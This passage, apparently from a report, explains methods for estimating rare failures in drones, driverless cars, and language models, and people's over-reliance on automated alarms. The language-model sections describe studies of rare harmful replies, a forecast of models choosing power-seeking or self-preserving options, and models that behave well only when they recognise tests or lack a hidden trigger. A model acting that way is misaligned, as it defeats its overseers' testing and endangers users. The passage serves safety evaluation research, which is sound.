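Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen whenever testers miss one of the separate regions where a system fails. The missed region can even account for most failures. If the drone could withstand only 3.8 standard deviations of wind from the right, it would crash about once in 13,600 landings. That is over 70 times the reported rate, but the 540 landings would still not reveal it.

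The last row of the table shows that the testers need no extra landings once they know about both regions, but finding every region is difficult. Arief and colleagues first collect examples of failures by any available method, then train a neural network to mark out the dangerous conditions. They adjust the network so that it may label safe conditions dangerous but never label dangerous conditions safe, which makes the final calculation an upper bound on the failure probability. This works if making a disturbance stronger never turns a failure back into a success. The drone example does not meet that condition if the testers describe the crosswind with a single number, because increasing that number from strong wind from the right to strong wind from the left passes through calm air, where the drone lands safely. The testers would have to treat the two directions as separate disturbances,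 and to do that they must already suspect that both matter.

Testers can also combine cases that are likely to cause failures with ordinary ones. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a 2026 method that does this. Testers first train a statistical model to estimate which conditions are likely to cause failures. They then draw some cases from those conditions and the rest from normal ones, and use the weighted results to calculate an upper confidence bound on the probability of failure. DNV reports that this method gave tighter bounds than plain simulation for a car's cruise control and a small drone.

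The ordinary cases limit how much a poor model can distort the estimate. If they make up a tenth of the sample, no result can have a weight above 10, so a single unexpected result can't dominate. They may also reveal a fairly common failure that is missing from the model. But only 54 of the 540 landings would be ordinary, and the chance that those 54 would include a crash from the right is about one in 18,000.

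### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose one in ten simulated pairs of aircraft comes within five miles, one in ten of those comes within two miles, and so on through six steps to a collision. The probability of a collision is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million.

The engineers first run 5,400 encounters and save the state of each one that reaches the first level. They start 5,400 new runs from those saved states, each with fresh random events, and count how many reach the second level. After six stages, they multiply the fractions of runs that reached the next level in each stage. If the runs in each stage were independent, 32,400 partial runs would give an error of about 10%.

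The method needs a measure of how close each run is to failure, and a poor measure can mislead it. If the valley's engineers used the water level at the upstream gauges, they would keep copying runs with heavy rain and discard those in which ice was building up below the town. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can underestimate a failure probability without any visible sign, just as importance sampling can. (Researchers have adapted both ideas to language models, which process text instead of wind or traffic.)

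### Tests of driverless cars

Importance sampling is harder for a whole car journey than for a single gust of wind because testers have to correct for every moment they altered. Suppose a gust has a 10% chance of occurring at each of 50 steps, and the testers raise this to 20%. The weight of a run is then the product of 50 corrections, which is about 360 with no gusts, 0.11 with ten, and 0.00003 with twenty, so a few runs can determine the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) report in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods do not scale to systems that make long series of decisions. They propose an adaptive method whose sampling depends on the current situation.

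Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, surrounded a car with simulated vehicles that drove normally nearly all the time and made a dangerous manoeuvre only at selected moments. They trained an AI model to choose which manoeuvre to make and when, and used importance sampling to correct for the added danger. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so ordinary training would have taught the model very little. The researchers cut the uneventful moments out of the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real car on tracks, with the other vehicles existing only in simulation, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

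Several of the same researchers have since turned this approach into a proposed test for regulators. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with two parts. One is a licensing test, in which the car faces 14 standard situations at several levels of risk and fails if it has a single collision. These situations represent 71.5% of crashes in the urban conditions studied. The other is a long drive through simulated traffic.

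The paper applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software. In the simulated drive, the software crashed about once every 330 miles, compared to about once every 330,000 miles for an average human driver. The simulator would have to be extremely inaccurate to account for this 1,000-fold difference. The software also sometimes stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts during the drive, a problem the developers then fixed. The results of the licensing test are less clear because the paper's abstract gives six situations passed and its main text gives eight.

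Testing only extraordinary events would miss failures that occur in routine traffic. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving driverless cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their long drive covers routine traffic as well as extraordinary events, so it can reveal failures that a tester would not have thought to look for.

### Whether to believe the simulator

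Running more simulations reduces the random error in the estimate but does not correct errors in the simulator. Suppose the true standard deviation of the crosswind is 10% larger than the drone's testers assumed. A wind that they placed at 4.75 standard deviations is then at 4.32, and crashes from the left are nearly eight times as common as they reported. Their reported error of 10% would not include this discrepancy, because it measures only random error.

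He and colleagues note that differences between simulation and reality can make a system look safer than it is. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of unusual driving situations and lists that gap among the recurring limitations, along with unrealistic scenarios and the behaviour of simulated road users.

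Real driving data can improve a simulator, but it contains few of the situations in which rare failures occur. Liu and colleagues modeled how drivers cut in front of other vehicles, using 11,701 recorded cases. If one reckless kind of cut-in never appeared in those cases, it could still make up as many as one in 3,900 cut-ins (the 95% upper confidence bound), and a simulator that generated only the recorded kinds would omit it.

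Engineers can compare a simulator with reality by running the same manoeuvre in both. For example, they can have a real car brake for a dummy pedestrian on a test track and check whether it stops where the simulated car did. They should write down the simulator's prediction first, because otherwise they could adjust the simulator until it matched. They should also choose manoeuvres in which the simulated car only just stops, because small errors matter most when the car is close to hitting someone. A simulator that is accurate for gentle braking can still be inaccurate for a skid.

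Road data allow a broader comparison. If simulated cars brake hard or pass close to cyclists much more or less often than real cars do, something in the simulator is wrong. Matching rates support the simulator's crash estimates only if crashes have similar causes to these common events, as with any event used as a stand-in for a rarer one.

The simulated sensors need a separate check. In Lee and colleagues' tests, ACAS X received readings without noise, although noise in real readings is one reason near collisions can't be eliminated. Those tests could reveal poor decisions made with good information, but not failures that begin with a bad reading. Tests of a driverless car have the same limit if the simulator gives the car's software the exact position of every pedestrian, instead of camera images from which the software must work it out.

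Simulated people can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The simulated pilots in the ACAS X tests obeyed every instruction perfectly, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after each later one. A real pilot who hesitated or climbed when told to descend could cause collisions that the simulation did not contain. But real pilots also receive an early warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out, so they should make fewer sudden manoeuvres towards other aircraft than the simulated pilots did.

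People may also change their behaviour because of the system. Drivers who learn that a driverless car always gives way may start cutting in front of it, and recordings made before the car was introduced will not show this. He and colleagues suggest that testers sample the weather, which does not depend on the car, according to its natural frequencies, but assume the reasonable worst case for people who react to the system. This gives a cautious figure for the risk instead of a best estimate.

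EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows virtual tests as evidence if the manufacturer demonstrates that its simulation tools are credible, including by comparing their results with physical tests. An assessor should check that the comparison covers the conditions in which the simulated failures occur, because good agreement in ordinary driving is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in those conditions.

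### Generated tornadoes and animals

In 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative AI model that produces simulated driving scenes. The scenes include things its cars would almost never encounter, such as a tornado or a large wild animal.

Engineers can use these scenes to find specific weaknesses, for example if the driving software ignores a generated elephant or steers towards a tornado. Before attributing the failure to the software, they would have to rule out a flaw in the scene, such as an elephant that flickers or that appears to the cameras but not to the car's other sensors.

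A success in simulation is harder to interpret, because a simulated tornado can look convincing while getting the forces on the car or the dust and debris in the air wrong. The generator may also have learned from few real examples. The weather model that Sun and colleagues trained without strong storms kept predicting milder ones, and a scene generator could have a similar weakness. Footage of the elephant may show what the animal looks like but not how it reacts to an approaching electric car. Outsiders will find it hard to check for such flaws because, as Shimanuki and colleagues observe, leading companies keep much of their methodology secret.

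Generated scenes also can't show how often a car will fail. If the software handled 1,000 generated tornadoes without a mistake, the zero-failure formula would put its failure probability below 0.3%, but only for tornadoes of the kind the generator produces. To apply the figure to real tornadoes, engineers would have to weight each scene by its real-world likelihood, as in importance sampling. Nobody knows that likelihood for a scene generated from a typed description.

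Physical tests can partly settle whether a failure found in simulation would also happen in reality. If the car fails to brake for a generated elephant, engineers can put a full-size model elephant on a test track and see whether the real sensors miss it too.

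## Estimating rare harmful behaviour in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer billions of queries a day. Suppose one model answers a billion a day, and on average one query in ten million leads to a harmful reply, such as usable instructions for making a poison. The model will then give about 100 harmful replies a day. But a test of 10,000 typical queries has about a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful reply.

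By the rule of three, if 10,000 sampled replies are all harmless, the upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful replies is about three in 10,000. At a billion replies a day, that would allow up to about 300,000 harmful replies daily. To lower the bound to one in ten million, a developer would have to check about 30 million replies and find them all harmless. Researchers have therefore adapted rare-event simulation methods to language models.

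### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same query can produce different replies.

A harmful reply rate of one in ten million can arise in two ways. One model might give harmful replies only, and always, to queries containing an odd phrase that appears in one query in ten million. Another might have a one in ten million chance of replying harmfully to any query. At a billion queries a day, both would give about 100 harmful replies a day. But repeating queries that lack the phrase would never reveal the first model's fault, and an attacker who learned the phrase could trigger it every time. With the second model, an attacker would need to send about seven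 million queries for an even chance of getting a harmful reply.

Testers who collect one reply per query can easily miss rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small, freely available models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. A language model judged which replies were harmful.

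| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model gave only its most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A user could get harmful answers to many of these requests by asking repeatedly, but a buyer who saw only the first column would think that four of the models refused nearly everything.

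### Estimating the probability of a rare input

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began this line of work with an easily defined event. They gave a model random strings of tokens, such as scrambled Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often a particular token would be its first choice for the next one. They always used the model's first choice, so only the input was random. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers.

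To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Plain sampling would usually not produce the target token even once in that many runs.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, choosing input tokens that make the event more likely. The other two use activations, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its output, and don't search for an input that triggers the event. The better of these two splits the activations from each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

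Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by recombining activations. The last method, fitting a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token.

Wu and Hilton still want better methods based on activations, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the outputs are effectively random, so the probability of any one of them is easy to calculate.

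*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested multilevel splitting on the same models and kinds of input. Each stage moves to activations that bring the target token closer to being the model's first choice. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

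The ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination beat splitting because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking whether a model might help someone make a weapon may reasonably prefer to count underestimates more heavily.

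The reference probabilities used to check the estimates are themselves uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Splitting can also reach activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore offer their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, and they have not tested the method on models of modern size.

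### Rare replies to a single query

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model will give a harmful reply to one particular request. They use importance sampling, with an unsafe copy of the model supplying the test cases:

1. They record the model's activations on a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, and calculate the average difference between them.
2. They shift the activations along that difference while the model writes, which makes harmful replies much more common.
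3. They bring this unsafe copy closer to the original, by blending the two models' token probabilities or by having the original take over after the first few tokens.
4. They collect replies from the copy, and the judge marks the harmful ones.
5. They weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the copy, as the drone's testers weighted each crash.

Estimates from 1,000 of these replies generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They also used it to estimate how often two models flatter or invent facts, and the reduction in samples was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

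The comparison is less informative about very rare replies. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with any probability from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000, and if the probability is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none. The researchers left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary replies included no harmful ones, so their lowest estimates were not independently checked. If the original model can write a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe copy almost never writes, the estimate will be too low and nothing in the results will show it. The drone's testers had the same problem with wind from the right.

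In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted methods that physicists developed for simulating molecules. They worked mainly with one prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros, and TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to know how often the model would continue the story in text that was very hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

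The algorithm cuts one continuation at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours hard text. It repeats this many thousands of times, increasingly favouring hard text, and finally corrects mathematically for this bias.

The algorithm used about 400 million tokens, roughly as many as the researchers used to generate 4.2 million ordinary continuations for comparison. It estimated probabilities several powers of ten smaller than any that could be estimated from the ordinary sample. Doubling the length of the run changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full value, so those estimates are probably correct only to within a factor of ten.

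Many of the hardest continuations were gibberish, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the formula treats as a very long word. A search for extreme scores can easily find flaws in the score instead of the behaviour researchers care about.

The algorithm also needs a score that changes gradually, as a readability score does, so that it can favour text slightly closer to the target. Whether a reply contains a working recipe for a poison is a yes-or-no judgement, so researchers would have to devise a substitute score that rises as a reply gets closer to being dangerous.

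### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

An accurate estimate for one query is not enough to predict what will happen across millions of different ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem using extreme value theory, the method that the shuttle's engineers applied to near misses. Here a near miss is a query that has a small chance of producing a harmful reply but did not produce one in the test.

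One way to estimate rare harmful behaviour is to measure each test query's chance of producing it, fit a line to the ten highest values, and extend the line to predict the most dangerous query in a much larger set. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4. If it moves another third of the remaining way with every tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will have an exponent of about −2.7, which is a 0.2% chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have a 1.7% chance.

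Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. They had another model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

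The other forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the most dangerous ones, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared to 34% for the extreme-value method.

To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the token probabilities without generating any replies. This measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword that indicated the harmful behaviour. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the behaviour had to be common enough to appear in a few hundred replies.

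They also forecast whether a business customer's instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical assistant, would lead the model to choose options that increased its own power or kept it running. The forecasts were accurate, but the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in a real task.

The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to continue, but nobody has checked this, and a line fitted to ten points can be badly wrong when extended that far.

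Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their own estimates. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, then used a random 30% of the 7,725 results to predict the worst of the rest. The prediction was accurate, but nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups. They were therefore predicting replies to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting replies to new requests.

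### Testing models from the outside

The methods above generally need a model's token probabilities or activations, which companies often keep private. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a system that only needs to send prompts and read replies. It turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using a second model's numerical map of its vocabulary. The paper applies it to ten freely available models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

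They looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power, and on the ten free models also for extreme repetition. RARETRAP keeps the tenth of the prompts with the longest replies, makes small changes to their random numbers, discards changes that shorten the replies too much, and repeats the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final group passed 20,000. The estimated probability was therefore

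1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 0.335 ≈ 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 on its highest setting, the estimate was about one in 76.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell inside the 95% range from plain sampling. They don't claim to have shown that the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities. Their lowest estimates were a few in 10,000, which is thousands of times higher than one in ten million.

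### Which queries, and who judges the replies

These estimates hold only for the queries the researchers chose. When Eshra and colleagues changed the model that generated the prompts, their estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote an overlong reply more than half the time with one set of prompts and less than 1% of the time with another. The researchers therefore use their figures to compare models on the same prompts, not to estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

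Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the estimated chance of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For Phi-4, rewording one request raised the estimate from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too small to check, but the higher one is large enough to matter if users phrase the request that way.

Attackers choose queries they expect to succeed, and they learn from failed attempts. A forecast based on last month's attacks is of little use for predicting how well a method invented next month will work. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only changes in the number of queries, not the kind.

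Rare harmful behaviour is harder to estimate in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software tools. If steps were independent, a one in ten million chance of a harmful action at each step would give a 1,000-step task a chance of about one in 10,000, but they are not, because an early mistake changes what the agent sees afterwards. Angell and colleagues tested single replies and suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user. The weights would then multiply at every turn, so a few conversations could dominate the estimate, as with long car journeys.

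Errors by the automated judge also matter more as the behaviour becomes rarer. If one reply in ten million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, about 99% of flagged replies will be harmless and the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. People can check the flagged replies, but they are much less likely to find harmful ones that the judge missed. A capable model might also produce harm that the judge can't recognise, such as a subtle flaw in a program.

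Angell and colleagues' table allows a rough check on how often their judge wrongly flagged harmless replies. If it had done so at random for one reply in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would have shown at least one "harmful" reply in 10,000 for about 63% of requests. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's replies. The rate could still have been higher for other models.

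### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test queries often differ from real ones. They may describe an implausibly neat emergency, use invented company names or resemble published tests in the model's training data. If a model behaves differently when it detects such clues, even accurate test results can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

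Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one in 10,000 real tasks, but never in a task it recognises as a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. A million tests would then produce about one harmful action instead of 100, and the developer would estimate the rate at one in a million, which is 100 times too low. If the agent recognised every test, it would take no harmful actions in testing, however many tests the developer ran.

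This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training may have taught the model to be especially careful with questions that look like safety tests. Tests can also overestimate harmful behaviour, because a model that takes a staged emergency for fiction might do things in it that it would not do in a real one.

Wu and Hilton discuss the most serious version, in which a model behaves well only when its input suggests that it is in training rather than in real use. Rare-event methods do not correct for this by themselves. Angell and colleagues' method may correctly estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a request that looks like a test, but that chance may differ for a similar request in real use. RARETRAP's strings of loosely related tokens look even less like ordinary use.

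Testers can measure how well a model recognises tests by mixing real and test conversations and asking the model which are which. They can also count how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning. However, a model may be able to spot tests when asked but not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and it may react to a clue without writing about it. A more direct check is to give the model pairs of tasks that differ only in clues that suggest a test, and compare its behaviour. If the behaviour changes, testers need to correct the results or design a new test.

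One remedy is to build tests from real usage. Eshra and colleagues describe OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those expected after release. These conversations contain fewer artificial clues and a more realistic mix of queries. Jones and colleagues likewise suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, though past queries can't reflect later changes in what people ask.

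Rare events are still scarce in realistic tests. A million realistic conversations without a harmful reply would support an upper bound of three in a million on the rate of harmful replies, which is 3,000 a day at a billion queries a day. Developers could apply the forecasting method to the same conversations to estimate the rates of rarer harmful replies, if they can measure how close each conversation came to producing harm.

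Agents are harder to test this way because an agent may take a different action from the recorded one. Testers then have to simulate how a website or a customer would have responded, and mistakes in the simulation can show the agent that the task is a test.

Wu and Hilton suggest a different approach for a model that behaves well only in training. Testers would define a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action on inputs drawn from it. They would have to define catastrophe strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident. Dangerous inputs are hard to find because a model could misbehave only after a signal that testers can't guess or forge, such as a password or a news event that has not yet happened. Importance sampling would probably never produce that signal. A method based on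 activations might not need to, but researchers have so far tested such methods only on tiny models and single tokens.

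## Testing the people who will rely on the system

A warning system protects a town only if somebody acts on its warnings. Suppose the valley's council has the AI model alert a duty officer, who checks the gauges and decides whether to sound the siren. If the model detects 99% of floods and the officer acts on 90% of its correct alarms (an invented figure), the town gets a warning in 0.99 × 0.90, or 89%, of floods. The chance of an unwarned flood is then 11 times the council's limit, even though the model meets its own target.

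The officer may dismiss a true alarm, obey a false one, or do nothing during a flood that the model has missed. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* uses the term "commission error" for following wrong advice and "omission error" for failing to act because the system is silent. An officer who has relied on the model for years may also be unable to read the gauges when the model breaks down. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* raises the same worry about trainee doctors who learn to examine the gut with AI assistance.

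Rare events make all of these mistakes more likely, because the officer gets little practice. At the council's chosen threshold, an alarm would reach the officer about once in two years, and about four in five would be false. An officer's first three alarms have a 49% chance of all being false. In that case, an officer who dismissed all three would have been right every time and would have no sign that the habit was dangerous.

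### Why people miss rare targets

Much of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of baggage. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 people search pictures somewhat like those X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When targets were rare, each person searched 2,000 pictures, only 20 of which contained a target.

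In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often noticed the target just after pressing the "no target" key out of habit. They asked 20 people to look for tools among toys, clothes and other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed without corrections | Tools missed with corrections |
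|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves. But the 10 participants who could do so each saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Hasty key presses explain only some of the misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who were looking for two rare letters. The students missed 32% of the targets. In more than half of those cases their eyes had never landed on the target, so a chance to correct the answer would not have helped. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

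Experts at work also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

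Besides the number of cancers, the two settings differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that people would be expected to try harder with patients they believe to be real, which would have reduced the misses in the clinic. With only 50 cancers, the 30% miss rate could plausibly be anything from 18% to 45%.

People also miss rare kinds of targets when they are mixed with more common ones. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

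These percentages don't apply directly to the valley's officer, who does not search pictures all day. They are most relevant to floods the model misses, when the officer would have to notice an unusual gauge reading after years of normal ones.

### Inserted threats in airport screening

Because real threats are rare, many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual share at 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the insertion, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. European rules require more training for screeners who catch too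 few insertions.

Laboratory results suggest that insertions improve detection, but only of the kinds of target inserted. In the eye-tracking experiment, Becker and colleagues added 50 extra targets and told people after each one that it had been there. Detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, every inserted target was the same letter, and detection of the other letter did not improve. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

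Insertions can measure individual screeners too, given enough of them. Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million insertions seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. With about 100 insertions per screener, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job. If a test of reliability r₁ becomes k times longer, its new reliability is

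r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes about 3.9 times as many insertions, or 390 per screener.

A high score is useful only if it predicts how well someone finds real weapons. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and found that screeners with higher scores caught more of the items. An earlier study they cite found such a link in one data set but not in another.

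Screeners can recognise some of the insertions. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images. After a correction for how the sample was chosen, 34% of images had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for items in a bag.

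Screeners at that airport caught 88% of insertions. If they caught all of the unrealistic third because those looked odd, they caught only about 82% of the rest, and that lower rate is a better guide to how well they detect real threats. Developers face the same problem when a language model recognises that it is being tested.

### When people follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

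Correct suggestions probably contributed to the 80%, so these falls probably overstate the harm compared with working alone. But the experiment may understate the danger in ordinary use, because its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a useful product's would be. If people are worse at noticing rare things, they may also be more likely to miss an error from a system that has been right for months.

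Studies in other specialities have found similar effects. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) reports that AI assistance led pathologists to miss some cancers, and that younger pathologists were the most vulnerable. Warning clinicians may not be enough to prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

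Soldiers made this kind of mistake with the American Patriot missile-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, report that the system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but also mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three people. The Patriot crews had time to examine the tracks and stop the attacks, but their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question unusual reports. Stanislav Petrov's training, by contrast, had given him a specific reason to doubt the Soviet satellite warning of 1983.

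The successes against missiles were weak grounds for that trust. Stopping nine missiles out of nine gives an upper confidence bound of 28% on the chance of failing to stop one, and it is no evidence about how often the system would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Tests before the war used hundreds of simulated aircraft and far fewer real ones, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions during the war. If the system misidentified one aircraft in 10,000, a test with 500 aircraft would have had about a 5% chance of revealing the fault. Many of the wartime flights also had features that the tests lacked.

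Razin and Alexander want training and design to match users' trust to how trustworthy the system is, rather than maximize it. They caution that explanations don't reliably do this, because the mere appearance of an explanation can make people trust a system more.

### How much one real success should count

Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft in an emergency and land it without a pilot's help. Its first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The operator said in a statement quoted by The Air Current that Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver.

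The operator says the pilots were conscious and capable throughout, although early reports suggested that they were incapacitated (Aviation A2Z, *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated*, 2025). The pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*).

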